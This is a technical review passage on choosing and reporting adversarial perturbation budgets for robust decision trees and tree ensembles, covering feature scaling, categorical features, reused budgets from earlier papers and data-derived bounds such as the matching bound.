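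The same budget can be harder to withstand on one dataset than on another, even when both are scaled the same way. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2022) scaled the features of several datasets to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the best that any classifier could do against an infinity-norm attacker. A budget of 0.1 did not lower this limit for a dataset on printing cylinders, but for one on blood donors it meant that no classifier could do better than always predicting the more common class.

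### Binary features, categories and missing values

The methods described so far treat every feature as a continuous number. For a binary feature with the values 0 and 1, a tree usually places its threshold at 0.5. A budget of 0.5 or more then lets the attacker move the feature across the threshold, while a smaller budget has no effect. A real flip is a change of 1, so for budgets between 0.5 and 1 a verification method can report evading inputs with impossible values such as 0.6.

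Chen and colleagues train with budgets from 0.05 to 0.3, which are too small to move a binary feature across a split. A split on such a feature therefore has an empty ambiguity set, and robust training treats it as safe. If the feature is a box that applicants tick on a form, the model may rely on the answer that is easiest to falsify.

With standard-deviation scaling, the change needed to flip a binary feature depends on how common each value is. The two values end up 2 units apart if half the examples have the value 1, and about 10 units apart if only 1% do. A budget of 1 reaches the midpoint for the first feature but not for the second, though flipping either may be equally easy in practice.

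One-hot encoding represents a feature with four categories as four binary columns, exactly one of which is 1. Switching category changes two columns by 1 each. Once the budget reaches 0.5, the attacker can produce all 16 combinations of zeros and ones, but only four correspond to a category. The others describe impossible cases, such as an applicant who is both employed and retired. To exclude them, one can test each of the four valid categories separately and use a box only for the remaining features.

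Another common approach is to number the categories. Gerlach and colleagues did this, and acknowledge that it puts some categories closer together than others, even if all of them should be equally far apart. Suppose someone numbers five payment methods alphabetically: bank transfer, card, cash, cheque and voucher. After min-max scaling, neighbours are 0.25 apart, so a budget of 0.25 lets an attacker change a card payment to a bank transfer or to cash, but not to a cheque. A different order would allow different changes. The number of categories also matters. With 51 categories, the same budget lets an attacker move up to twelve categories in either direction.

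In *Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models* (Vos, 2020), the user lists which other categories an attacker can reach from each category, instead of assigning numerical distances between them. In Vos's example, a speaker of British English can pass as a speaker of American or Australian English. The training algorithm tries every way of dividing the categories between the two branches. Ten categories take about a thousand attempts, and each additional category doubles that number.

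Integer features have a milder form of the problem with binary features. If the number of late payments runs from 0 to 20, one payment corresponds to 0.05 after min-max scaling. A budget of 0.03 is too small to change the count, but it can still cross a threshold at 3.5 payments, which is only 0.025 away from three. Shrinking the perturbation interval for each such feature until both ends are values that can occur fixes this, and in this example leaves only the value three. The same rule removes the impossible flips of binary features at budgets between 0.5 and 1.

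A missing value has no position on the scale, so there is no interval around it. If the software fills the gap with the column's mean, leaving a field blank moves the value to the mean, which is a small change for some inputs and a large one for others. XGBoost instead treats missing values separately from numbers, so no budget describes the effect of leaving a field blank. An auditor who thinks attackers might leave a field blank should test each input with and without the value. Sparse data files can leave out zeros, which XGBoost then reads as missing.

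### Separate limits for each feature and direction

Separate budgets $\epsilon_j$ for each feature make a common scale unnecessary, and Chen and colleagues say that they normalised for simplicity.

For positive budgets that are the same in both directions, the two approaches are equivalent. Most scalings subtract some number $m_j$ from the feature and divide by another number $s_j$. The subtraction doesn't affect the size of a change, so

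$$\max_j\frac{\lvert\delta_j\rvert}{s_j}\le\epsilon\quad\text{is the same condition as}\quad\lvert\delta_j\rvert\le\epsilon_j=\epsilon\,s_j\ \text{for every }j$$

Under min-max scaling, $s_j$ is the feature's range. If ages run from 18 to 98 and incomes from 0 to 1,000,000, a budget of 0.05 lets age change by up to four years and income by up to 50,000. Someone who considers one year and 5,000 more realistic can enter those limits directly, or get the same box by dividing ages by 20 and incomes by 100,000 and keeping the budget of 0.05. Choosing min-max scaling therefore sets how far each feature may move, even if the person choosing it regards it as routine data preparation.

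Separate limits can also represent constraints that dividing by $s_j$ cannot, such as a feature that stays fixed or can only increase. GROOT, the algorithm for training robust trees in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020), supports such constraints. The user specifies how the attacker can change each feature, and GROOT converts this into a pair $(\epsilon_l,\epsilon_r)$, the largest permitted decrease and increase.

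| What the attacker can do | Pair |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) |
| Increase the feature without limit | (0, ∞) |
| Decrease the feature without limit | (∞, 0) |
| Set the feature to any value | (∞, ∞) |
| Change it by up to $\epsilon$ either way | ($\epsilon$, $\epsilon$) |
| Change it by different amounts each way | ($\epsilon_l$, $\epsilon_r$) |

If every feature has the pair $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$, this is the ordinary infinity-norm budget. With other pairs, the ambiguity set becomes lopsided. An example to the left of a threshold $\eta$ can cross it if $x_j+\epsilon_r>\eta$, and one to the right can cross it if $x_j-\epsilon_l\le\eta$. If applicants can overstate their income by up to 5,000 but never understate it, then for a split at 50,000, an applicant with 48,000 is ambiguous and one with 52,000 is not. A symmetric budget of 5,000 would make both ambiguous.

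These pairs also affect which thresholds are worth trying. An ordinary algorithm needs to try only the thresholds at which an example changes sides. GROOT also tries those at which an example starts or stops being able to cross the threshold. For an example at 3.3 that can move by 0.2 in either direction, it tries 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5.

GROOT's users can also restrict the attack to one class, such as spam. This is equivalent to shrinking the box around every legitimate email to a single point. The restriction can raise robust accuracy but never lower it, so the result is not comparable with a figure for attacks on both classes.

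ROCT, the method in Vos and Verwer's 2022 paper, searches for the most robust tree of a given depth. It also takes separate left and right limits, which are fractions of each feature's range because the features run from 0 to 1. But both papers use the same symmetric budget for every feature in their comparisons on real datasets. Vos and Verwer explain that, for ROCT, this makes it easy to vary the attacker's strength by changing one number. These comparisons therefore provide little evidence of how well the methods perform when some features are fixed or can move in only one direction.

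Under logarithmic or quantile scaling, the permitted change in a feature depends on its starting value, so the budget does not correspond to a fixed pair for each feature. In the table of incomes, the logarithmic budget allows an income of 30,000 to fall by 15,000 or rise by 30,000, and an income of 100,000 to fall by 50,000 or rise by 100,000. The reachable inputs still form a box, so the same methods apply.

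The choice of scale also affects average minimum distance. Vos and Verwer chose not to report this metric because it assumes that an attacker can change every feature freely and with equal effort.

### What to state alongside the budget

Robustness results for a dataset of 768 diabetes patients can depend heavily on a feature scale that is left unstated. Chen and colleagues scaled the features from 0 to 1 and trained an ordinary decision tree with a test accuracy of 74.7%. The average minimum distance for correctly classified inputs was 0.060. At most 60% of those inputs can therefore have a distance above 0.1, so the tree's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 is at most 45%.

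Vos and Verwer report 72.0% for an ordinary tree on the same dataset at the same budget, but don't mention scaling. They probably applied the budget of 0.1 to the original units. Several columns, including age, contain whole numbers, and a change of 0.1 is too small to cross a threshold midway between two such values. The trees are not identical, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

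Gerlach and colleagues likewise give budgets from 0.06 for a credit dataset down to 0.00015 for one on payment fraud. They explain how they numbered the categories but not whether they scaled the other columns, so a reader can't convert these budgets into months or amounts of money.

To make a budget reproducible, a report needs to state:

- **The scaling.** This includes the formula and the numbers used for each feature, such as its minimum and maximum.
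- **The data behind those numbers.** In five-fold cross-validation, each round trains on four fifths of the data, so the highest earner in the income example is missing from one of the five training sets. If each round sets its own scale, a budget of 0.05 permits a change of 50,000 in four rounds and 10,000 in the fifth.
- **Any clipping.** Capping incomes at 200,000 before scaling also reduces the permitted change from 50,000 to 10,000. Clipping test inputs matters as well. Reducing an income of 1,500,000 to the training maximum of 1,000,000 doesn't change the leaf it reaches in an ordinary tree, but brings it 500,000 closer to every income threshold. Trimming only the box to the training range has no effect on such a tree, because it has no thresholds outside that range.
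- **The features held fixed.** Binary features and categories belong on this list if the budget is too small to change them, even if nobody meant to exclude them. The report should also explain how it treats whole numbers and missing values.

A table of the largest permitted decrease and increase for each feature, in its original units, provides most of this information. It also helps readers who know the data but not the robustness literature notice that a budget of 0.05 allows a household to gain 60 people.

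## Budgets taken over from earlier papers

The quickest way to choose a budget is to reuse one that an earlier paper published for the same dataset. For trees, the obvious source is Chen and colleagues, who trained robust models on a dozen datasets in 2019, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. They treat the budget, epsilon, as a hyperparameter, a setting the user picks before training, and expect larger values to give more robust models. They don't explain why they use 0.3 for one dataset and 0.05 for another.

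The table lists their training budgets next to the budgets in two later papers. Andriushchenko and Hein used theirs to measure robust test error. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues tested ordinary random forests and a restricted kind of forest that is quick to verify.

| Dataset | What it contains | Chen and colleagues, training | Andriushchenko and Hein, test | Calzavara and colleagues, test |
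|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | tumour measurements | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| MNIST | ten handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | two of the digits | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 |
| diabetes | patient records | 0.2 | 0.05 | – |
| cod-rna | RNA sequences | 0.2 | 0.025 | – |
| covtype | types of forest cover | 0.2 | – | – |
| ionosphere | radar signals | 0.2 | – | – |
| ijcnn1 | engine signals | 0.1 | – | – |
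| Fashion-MNIST | images of clothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 (two classes) |
| HIGGS | particle collisions | 0.05 | – | – |
| Sensorless | electric motor faults | 0.05 | – | – |
| webspam | spam web pages | 0.05 | – | 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0006 |
| REWEMA | malware | – | – | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | – | 8/255 (0.031) | – |
| GTS | pairs of traffic signs | – | 8/255 (0.031) | – |

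Only breast-cancer and the image datasets have the same budget in the first and second columns. Other papers add more values. Vos and Verwer tested diabetes at 0.1, probably in the original units, and Chen and colleagues verified their MNIST ensemble at 0.2 in their other 2019 paper.

Chen and colleagues give the Fashion-MNIST budget as 0.3 in the caption of their example images, but as 0.1 in their results table and a later figure. The smaller value is probably right. Anyone who copied the one in the caption would train against an attacker with three times the budget.

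### What the 2019 training budgets produced

Chen and colleagues measured the average minimum distance for correctly classified inputs, using up to 5,000 test examples per dataset. They did not report robust accuracy at these budgets, so their results show how much training with a given budget changed the average minimum distance.

The next table covers their boosted trees. The last column is the robust model's average distance divided by its training budget, so a value below 1 means the average was smaller than the budget.

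| Dataset | Training budget | Accuracy, ordinary → robust | Average distance, ordinary → robust | Distance ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.201 → 0.406 | 1.35 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.064 → 0.315 | 1.05 |
| diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.047 → 0.114 | 0.57 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.031 → 0.037 | 0.37 |
| cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 | 0.27 |
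| Fashion-MNIST* | 0.1 | 90.3% → 90.3% | 0.049 → 0.156 | 1.56 |
| MNIST* | 0.3 | 98.0% → 98.0% | 0.072 → 0.373 | 1.24 |
| webspam* | 0.05 | 99.2% → 98.3% | 0.024 → 0.049 | 0.98 |
| Sensorless* | 0.05 | 99.7% → 98.7% | 0.023 → 0.035 | 0.70 |
| HIGGS* | 0.05 | 76.0% → 70.9% | 0.014 → 0.022 | 0.44 |
| covtype* | 0.2 | 87.7% → 84.7% | 0.061 → 0.081 | 0.41 |

The distances for the datasets with an asterisk come from an attack, because the exact method handles only two classes and ran out of time on the largest models. An attack can miss the smallest successful change, so these distances may be too large. Both methods ran on the robust model for telling twos from sixes, where the attack gave 0.406 and the exact method gave 0.315. If the attack overstated the average distance for all ten digits by the same proportion, the true average is about 0.29, slightly below the training budget.

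Robust training increased the average distance on every dataset, but the average exceeded the budget on only four of the eleven. The clearest failure was on cod-rna, where the robust model's average distance was only about a quarter of the budget. That model was also 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary model, even though its trees were one level deeper.

As with the single tree for diabetes patients, a low average distance limits this model's robust accuracy, which is at most 24% at a budget of 0.2. Training the model with that budget did not make it robust to changes of that size.

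The difference between the digits and the RNA data probably comes from where the feature values lie. Andriushchenko and Hein note that more than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. With a budget of 0.3, a split at 0.5 has an ambiguity set from 0.2 to 0.8, and few pixels fall inside it. They found that almost all thresholds in their robust trees were between 0.3 and 0.7, while most thresholds in ordinary trees were very close to 0 or 1, where a small change can push a pixel across them. A feature whose values are packed into a narrow part of the range, like household occupancy in the housing data, has no such safe thresholds.

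The effect of a budget also depends on the type of model. For diabetes, Chen and colleagues also trained single trees with a budget of 0.2. The average distance rose to 0.203, just past the budget, but accuracy fell by about six points to 68.8%. With the same budget, the boosted trees reached only 0.114, and their accuracy rose by an amount equivalent to two of the 154 test patients.

### From training budgets to test budgets

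Changing the test budget changes what the evaluation measures, whereas one can lower a training budget that is too large and train again without changing the evaluation. Andriushchenko and Hein needed test budgets for eleven datasets, and they are unusually open about where those budgets came from.

The budget for breast-cancer is the 0.3 that Chen and colleagues had used in training. The budgets for images follow values established in work on neural networks. The earlier budgets were divided by four for diabetes and by eight for cod-rna so that robust models could still achieve a test error comparable to that of ordinary ones.

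Reusing the image budgets let them compare trees with neural networks from several other papers without having to train those networks. The table's last column gives the lowest proven upper bound on robust test error among these networks.

| Dataset | Budget | Trees, test error | Trees, robust test error | Best network, proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.7% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 14.2% | 23.2% | 30.7% |
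| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.5% | 74.7% | 68.0% |

The trees did better than the best network on Fashion-MNIST and worse on the other two datasets. Most of their robust test error on CIFAR-10 comes from the 58.5% of photographs that they misclassify even without an attack. Andriushchenko and Hein acknowledge that trees testing single pixels are poorly suited to such images.

They also tested the MNIST ensemble that Chen and colleagues had trained at 0.3. Its robust test error at 0.3 was 31.2%, although its average distance under attack had been 0.373. The average can exceed the budget even when many inputs fall below it, because a few very large distances raise the average. On Fashion-MNIST the contrast was greater, with a robust test error of 65.1% at 0.1 and an average distance of 0.156. But the ordinary test error of that ensemble was 14.4%, compared with 9.7% in the original paper, so the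 robust error and the average distance may not come from exactly the same model.

Although the budget is the same, a difference in tree depth also weakens the comparison with Andriushchenko and Hein's own trees. They let their trees for these two datasets grow to a depth of 30, while the earlier ensembles had a depth of 8, and they concede that greater depth might have helped the earlier method as well.

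### Budgets that are too hard or too easy

The diabetes and cod-rna tests remained difficult with the reduced budgets. On cod-rna, Andriushchenko and Hein's ordinary boosted trees had a test error of 3.4%, and their robust trees had 6.9%. That is twice as high, so "comparable" is a loose description, but the robust trees lowered robust test error at a budget of 0.025 from 37.6% to 21.3%.

For diabetes, the reduced budget of 0.05 may still be too large for boosted trees to be useful. Their robust trees had a robust test error of 35.7%, and those trained with the method of Chen and colleagues had 40.3%. In the full dataset, 268 of the 768 patients have diabetes, so a model that declares every patient healthy has an error of about 35% at any budget. The stump ensembles did a little better, with 31.8% and 30.5%. Ranking the two kinds of boosted trees against each other doesn't show whether either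 is better than a model that ignores its input.

A more basic problem is that choosing the budget by what robust models can achieve makes the size of the attack depend on the strength of the available defences. Better training methods would allow a larger budget, even if the patients and measuring instruments stayed the same. The rule is reasonable for comparing training methods, since a test that every method fails can't rank them. But it gives someone deploying a model no reason to think that 0.05 covers the errors in a patient's record.

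A borrowed budget can also make the test too easy. At 8/255, ordinary trees that distinguish speed-limit-100 signs from roadworks signs had a robust test error of only 6.0%. Robust training with the method of Chen and colleagues raised this error to 9.7%. Andriushchenko and Hein's method lowered it to 4.7%, but raised the ordinary test error from 0.9% to 2.6%. By contrast, ordinary trees that distinguish sandals from sneakers had a robust test error of 99.8% at a budget of 0.1. Both budgets come from research on neural networks for images, and it is impossible to tell from their size alone how severe the test will be for trees.

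### The same digits at budgets twenty times apart

Calzavara and colleagues use a budget of at most 0.015 for telling twos from sixes, one twentieth of the 0.3 in the two 2019 papers. If pixels have 256 levels of grey, a budget of 0.015 allows each pixel to change by about four levels, and a budget of 0.3 by about 76.

Part of the explanation may be the method Calzavara and colleagues use. They require any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than twice the budget apart, which rules out incompatible attacks on different trees. An attacker who changes a feature can then affect only one of the trees that test it, so a program can check the trees one at a time and combine the results.

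This requirement becomes more restrictive as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.015, thresholds on the same pixel must be more than 0.03 apart, so about thirty trees can use that pixel. At 0.3, the thresholds would have to be more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees could use it. Calzavara and colleagues observe that larger budgets make the requirement harder to enforce and can reduce accuracy, though they don't give this as their reason for choosing small budgets.

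Small budgets do have an advantage for testing ordinary forests, because they can expose a weakness while still leaving differences between models. An ordinary forest of 101 trees classified 99% of the twos and sixes correctly. Its robust accuracy was 94% at a budget of 0.005 and between 62% and 72% at 0.015, where the verification program could not settle every image within its time limit. At 0.3, an ordinary ensemble fails on nearly every image, so there is little difference between models to measure.

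The restricted forest of the same size had a robust accuracy of 94% at a budget of 0.015, and the robust boosted trees of Andriushchenko and Hein had 96.2% at 0.3. Comparing these accuracies without their budgets would be misleading, because the second budget is twenty times as large, assuming that both papers scale pixels from 0 to 1. Nobody tested the restricted forest at 0.3, so it might not fail there, but its result at 0.015 gives no reason to expect similar robust accuracy at the larger budget.

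The gap is wider for webspam, where Chen and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.05, 83 times the largest budget of Calzavara and colleagues. In their later paper, Calzavara and colleagues do give reasons for the smaller budget. They wanted to stay in line with previous work and to see roughly the same drop in robustness as on their other datasets. They also cite an earlier finding that the certified minimum distance on webspam is one order of magnitude smaller than on MNIST, and conclude that models for webspam would be too fragile to use at larger budgets.

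The finding supports dividing the budget by about ten, but they divided it by 25. The drops in accuracy were not very similar either. At the largest budget, the robust accuracy of the ordinary forest of 101 trees was lower than its ordinary accuracy by 13 points on webspam, 20 on REWEMA, about 32 on the digits and about 45 on Fashion-MNIST. Still, a stated reason lets readers check whether the budget works as intended, which they can't do for the 2019 budget of 0.05.

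It is also hard to say whether a spam filter is "too fragile to use" without knowing how much spammers can change its features. A budget of 0.01 is relevant only if they can change a feature by that much. If they can do so easily, a filter that fails at 0.01 is fragile in practice, and testing it at 0.0006 hides the problem.

### What a shared budget is good for

The strongest reason to reuse a budget is to compare methods, including their speed. *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees*, a bachelor's thesis by Demirören (2025), presents RobTree, an algorithm that searches for the most robust tree of depth two. RobTree ran up to a hundred times faster than ROCT, the method of Vos and Verwer.

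The budget is part of the search problem that both programs solve. Demirören proves that it is enough to try thresholds equal to a training example's value plus the largest permitted increase, which gives half as many candidates as ROCT considers. Changing the budget moves all these thresholds and changes which examples can cross them. Running times measured at different budgets are therefore for different problems, as are robust accuracies.

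When researchers reuse a budget to compare their results with an earlier paper's, it hardly matters if the original choice had no justification. But the rest of the set-up must also match, including the feature scaling, the split into training and test data, and the definition of robust accuracy. A researcher who reuses a budget should therefore copy the scaling too, and cite the paper that both came from.

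A ranking at a shared budget may also favour the method whose design suits that budget. The restricted forests of Calzavara and colleagues do well at 0.015 but would be difficult to build at 0.3. Robust boosted trees are better suited to the larger budget on MNIST, where most pixels are black or white and a threshold near the middle of the scale reduces accuracy only slightly. Choosing between these methods for a new dataset would require knowing which of the two budgets is closer to the real threat.

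Published budgets are least helpful when the data are new. Demirören gives the example of an insurer that covers a car accident only if the driver's blood alcohol level was at most the legal limit of 0.05. Drivers just above the limit have a reason to lower the reading slightly, so a tree with its threshold at 0.03 is safer than one with its threshold at 0.05.

Suppose the insurer borrows a budget of 0.1 from the thesis, which uses it in a worked example with two invented data points. For raw readings, this budget is twice the legal limit, and a driver with a level of 0.12 could appear to have 0.02 and pass under either tree. If readings run from 0 to 0.25 and the insurer rescales them to run from 0 to 1, the same budget allows a change of only 0.025 in the raw reading. A driver at 0.07 could then appear to have 0.045 and pass under the tree with the threshold at 0.05, but not the one at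 0.03. Instead of borrowing a budget, the insurer can calculate one from the data or a baseline model, or find out how far a driver could really alter the reading.

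## Calculating a budget from the data or from a baseline model

The insurer could calculate a budget without knowing how drivers tamper with their readings. In 2022, Vos and Verwer published a procedure that needs only labelled data and finds the budgets at which the two classes begin to overlap. In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues published a procedure that trains an ordinary model and finds the budget at which attacks on it begin to succeed. Both groups wanted to replace budgets they considered arbitrary, which for Vos and Verwer included those in their own GROOT paper. Gerlach and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, all earlier budgets were arbitrary, but this overlooks the 2022 procedure.

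### Overlapping boxes

If the boxes around two inputs from different classes share a point, an attacker can turn either input into that point. A classifier gives the point only one label, so at most one of the two inputs can count towards robust accuracy, whatever the type of model or training method.

Under the infinity norm, the boxes around $x$ and $z$ share a point exactly when $\lVert x-z\rVert_\infty\le 2\epsilon$, because each input can move by up to $\epsilon$. In an example with six inputs and one feature, class 0 has inputs at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, and class 1 has inputs at 0.42, 0.62 and 0.90. With a budget of 0.05, only the boxes around 0.42 and 0.50 overlap, so every classifier gets at least one of the six inputs wrong under attack.

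With a budget of 0.07, the boxes of three pairs of inputs from opposite classes overlap: 0.30 with 0.42, 0.50 with 0.42, and 0.50 with 0.62. A classifier can resolve all three conflicts by accepting errors on just two inputs, 0.42 and 0.50. To count the unavoidable errors, Vos and Verwer build a graph from the data. Each input is a node, with class 0 on one side and class 1 on the other, and a line joins two nodes on opposite sides if their boxes overlap. The graph is called bipartite because every line runs between the two sides.

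A matching is a set of lines that have no node in common. Each line in a matching forces at least one error, and since no input belongs to two of the lines, these errors fall on different inputs. If the largest matching has $M$ lines and the data contain $n$ inputs, then for every classifier

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)\le 1-\frac{M}{n}$$

| Budget | Overlapping pairs (class 0 with class 1) | A largest matching | Bound |
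|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50–0.42 | 0.50–0.42 | 5/6 |
| 0.07 | 0.30–0.42, 0.50–0.42, 0.50–0.62 | 0.30–0.42, 0.50–0.62 | 4/6 |
| 0.21 | the same three, and 0.10–0.42, 0.30–0.62, 0.50–0.90 | 0.10–0.42, 0.30–0.62, 0.50–0.90 | 3/6 |

The bound is also attainable, at least in principle. By König's theorem, the largest matching in a bipartite graph has as many lines as the smallest set of nodes that touches every line. Outside that set, no boxes of opposite classes overlap, so a classifier can label all of those boxes correctly and make errors only on inputs in the set.

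At a budget of 0.07, the smallest such set is 0.42 and 0.50. A stump with its threshold at 0.46 classifies the other four inputs correctly under attack, because 0.30 can rise only to 0.37 and 0.62 can fall only to 0.55. At a budget of 0.05, a stump with its threshold at 0.56 classifies five correctly. Vos and Verwer found that the best trees of depth one or two reached the bound on some of their training sets, although real data are rarely this simple.

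At 0.21 the bound reaches its minimum of 3/6, which is the accuracy of always predicting one class. The bound cannot fall below the share of the more common class, because a matching has at most as many lines as the smaller class has inputs.

### Budgets at 25, 50 and 75% of the range

Vos and Verwer calculated the bound on eight datasets for budgets from 0 to 0.5. It falls at very different budgets on different datasets, as the comparison of printing cylinders and blood donors at 0.1 showed. At budgets where the bound has not begun to fall, the attacker creates no unavoidable errors. Once it has fallen to the share of the more common class, no model can do better than always predicting that class, so comparing training methods is pointless.

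They therefore take three budgets from the part of each curve in between, where the bound has fallen by 25, 50 and 75% of its range. For example, if the bound is 100% at a budget of zero and 60% of the inputs belong to the more common class, the three budgets are those at which the bound is 90%, 80% and 70%. On a very small dataset the bound moves in large steps, so the budgets can match these levels only roughly. In the example with six inputs, the bound drops by a third of its range at each of the budgets 0.04, 0.06 and 0.20.

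The resulting tests clearly separate ordinary trees from robust ones. Vos and Verwer report that ordinary decision trees had an average robust accuracy of 38.8% across the eight datasets and three budgets, which is worse than always predicting the more common class. GROOT averaged 72.6% and the best version of ROCT 73.5%. TREANT, an earlier method for training robust trees, scored lower than both, at 69.2%, partly because it often ran out of time.

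Where ROCT's tree was proven to be the best of its depth, GROOT's was usually within 5% of it on the training data. There was little left to gain with trees of that size, so the small differences between the robust methods don't mean that the budgets were badly chosen.

### Class separation

A simpler method is to measure how far apart the classes are in the data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) calls a dataset $r$-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart in the infinity norm. At every budget below $r$, the boxes around inputs with different labels don't overlap, so the matching bound is 100%.

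The paper measures the separation of 13 tabular datasets and reports that their features run from 0 to 1. In some datasets, inputs with different labels are practically identical, so the paper first removes the fewest inputs needed to leave a gap. The table shows eight of the 13.

| Dataset | Inputs | Features | of which binary | Share of inputs kept | Smallest distance between classes, $2r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
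| ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 1 | 100% | 0.80 |
| heart | 270 | 20 | 13 | 100% | 0.13 |
| breastcancer | 683 | 9 | 0 | 100% | 0.11 |
| diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 0.11 |
| bank2 | 41,188 | 63 | 53 | 100% | 0.0004 |
| spambase | 4,601 | 57 | 0 | 100% | 0.000063 |
| mammo | 961 | 14 | 13 | 83% | 0.33 |
| compasbin | 6,907 | 12 | 12 | 68% | 1.00 |

The smallest set of inputs whose removal leaves no conflicts is the minimum vertex cover in König's theorem. The share of inputs that remain after this removal is the matching bound at a budget close to zero. In compasbin, a dataset on reoffending with every feature reduced to yes or no, many people have identical feature values but different outcomes, so the bound starts at 68% rather than 100%.

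The smallest distance is a poor guide to a budget because it depends on a single pair of inputs. For spambase, a dataset of emails, it would limit the budget to about 0.00003, but Moshkovitz and colleagues used a budget of 0.05 to train robust trees on this dataset with the method of Chen and colleagues. The robust trees had an average minimum distance of 0.04 and an accuracy of 87%, compared with 0.00 (rounded) and 92% for ordinary trees.

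In the breast-cancer data, for example, half the smallest distance is about 0.055, but the robust stumps of Andriushchenko and Hein kept a robust accuracy of 89.1% at a budget of 0.3. Only a few inputs of one class lie close to the other class, and the matching bound reflects this because it counts unavoidable errors. One mislabelled input can reduce the smallest distance to almost nothing, but it changes the size of the largest matching by at most one.

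Good separation also doesn't guarantee a tree small enough to use. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that if the $d$ features run from −1 to 1 and the data are $r$-separated, some tree of depth at most $6d/r$ classifies every training input correctly and robustly. But in their counterexample, every feature is −1 or 1 and the label depends on whether the number of features equal to 1 is odd or even. Although the classes are as far apart as possible, a tree with accuracy $0.5+\gamma$ has size at least $\gamma 2^d$. With 30 features, 60% accuracy requires a tree of more than 100 million nodes.

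They also measure a stricter kind of separation, in which a weighted sum of the features distinguishes the classes. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can change the sum by at most $\epsilon$, so a margin of $\gamma$ between each class and the cut-off protects every input against budgets below $\gamma$. They had to remove 5% of the ionosphere inputs to separate the classes this way, and the margin was then only 0.0007. The other measure, half the smallest distance between the classes, is 0.40. Whether a budget looks small or large compared with the separation of the classes therefore depends heavily on which classifiers one considers.

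### Sparse data and many features

The matching bound is least useful for data with many features and few inputs. Two boxes overlap only if their inputs are within $2\epsilon$ of each other on every feature. Suppose two inputs of opposite classes have an even chance of being that close on any one feature, independently of the others. Their boxes would overlap one time in four with two features, but only about once in 17 billion with 34, the number in the ionosphere data. The 351 inputs in that dataset form fewer than 31,000 pairs of opposite classes, so probably none of their boxes would overlap.

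For the same reason, adding a column of random numbers can raise the bound but never lower it. The column contains no information about the class, but it can increase the distances between inputs, and the bound allows for a classifier that memorises each input's position.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived the same limit from the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, and suggested using it to judge whether a budget is large or small. To test this, they calculated the distances between 2,000 images from each of two classes and looked for the largest matching. For threes and sevens from MNIST, and for two classes of Fashion-MNIST, the limit in the infinity norm stayed at practically 100% until the budget reached 0.5, then fell to 50%.

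The sudden fall occurs because, when features run from 0 to 1, a box of radius 0.5 around any input contains the point where every feature is 0.5, which for images is a uniform grey. All the boxes then overlap, and no classifier can do better than always predicting the more common class. Until the radius is close to 0.5, the boxes around an image of a three and an image of a seven rarely overlap, because most pixels are black or white and the two images nearly always differ somewhere by almost the full range. The rule of 25, 50 and 75% would therefore place all three budgets at about 0.5 on these images.

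On two classes of CIFAR-10, the bound stayed at 100% up to a budget of 0.2, although Bhagoji and colleagues knew of no defence at the time that had worked above 0.1.

The same problem is most extreme in datasets with only binary features, which make up six of the 13 that Moshkovitz and colleagues measured. Below a budget of 0.5, only identical inputs have overlapping boxes, so the bound is flat. At 0.5, it drops in a single step to the share of the more common class, so no budget gives a bound in between.

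The bound can also be too high when there are few features. For the diabetes data, it is 100% at a budget of zero because no two patients with different diagnoses have identical records. Yet the boosted trees of Chen and colleagues classified only 77% to 79% of patients correctly without an attack. The dataset's 768 patients are too few to show how much the two groups really overlap. The three budgets therefore come from a range whose upper end no known model approaches.

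Bhagoji and colleagues work out a case in which one can calculate the true limit. The two classes are equally common. In one class, feature $i$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation 1, and in the other it has mean $-\mu_i$. If the features are independent, the best possible robust accuracy against an infinity-norm attacker is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\sum_{i}\max(\lvert\mu_i\rvert-\epsilon,\,0)^2}\right)$$

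where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With two features and means of 1.0 and 0.3, this gives 85% at a budget of zero, 76% at 0.3 and 50% at 1.0. At 0.3, the second feature becomes useless, because the attacker can move both classes to the same average. A finite sample from these distributions contains no two identical inputs, so the matching bound for it starts at 100%, 15 points too high.

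The bound tends to err in this direction because it allows for a classifier fitted to the particular sample, which does better on that sample than on new data. A low bound is therefore strong evidence that a budget is too large for the data, but there is only weak evidence from a high bound that anyone could train a model to withstand that budget.

The bound is also weaker with more than two classes. Suppose three inputs come from three different classes and each pair of their boxes overlaps. All three boxes then share a point, so a classifier can get at most one of the inputs right. But the largest matching has only one line, so the bound is two thirds. Vos and Verwer state their theorem only for two classes.

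### The budget at which attacks begin to succeed

Gerlach and colleagues start from an ordinary random forest, trained without any attempt at robustness. They define the success rate of an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ as

$$\eta(\epsilon)=1-\frac{\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)}{\mathrm{Acc}}$$

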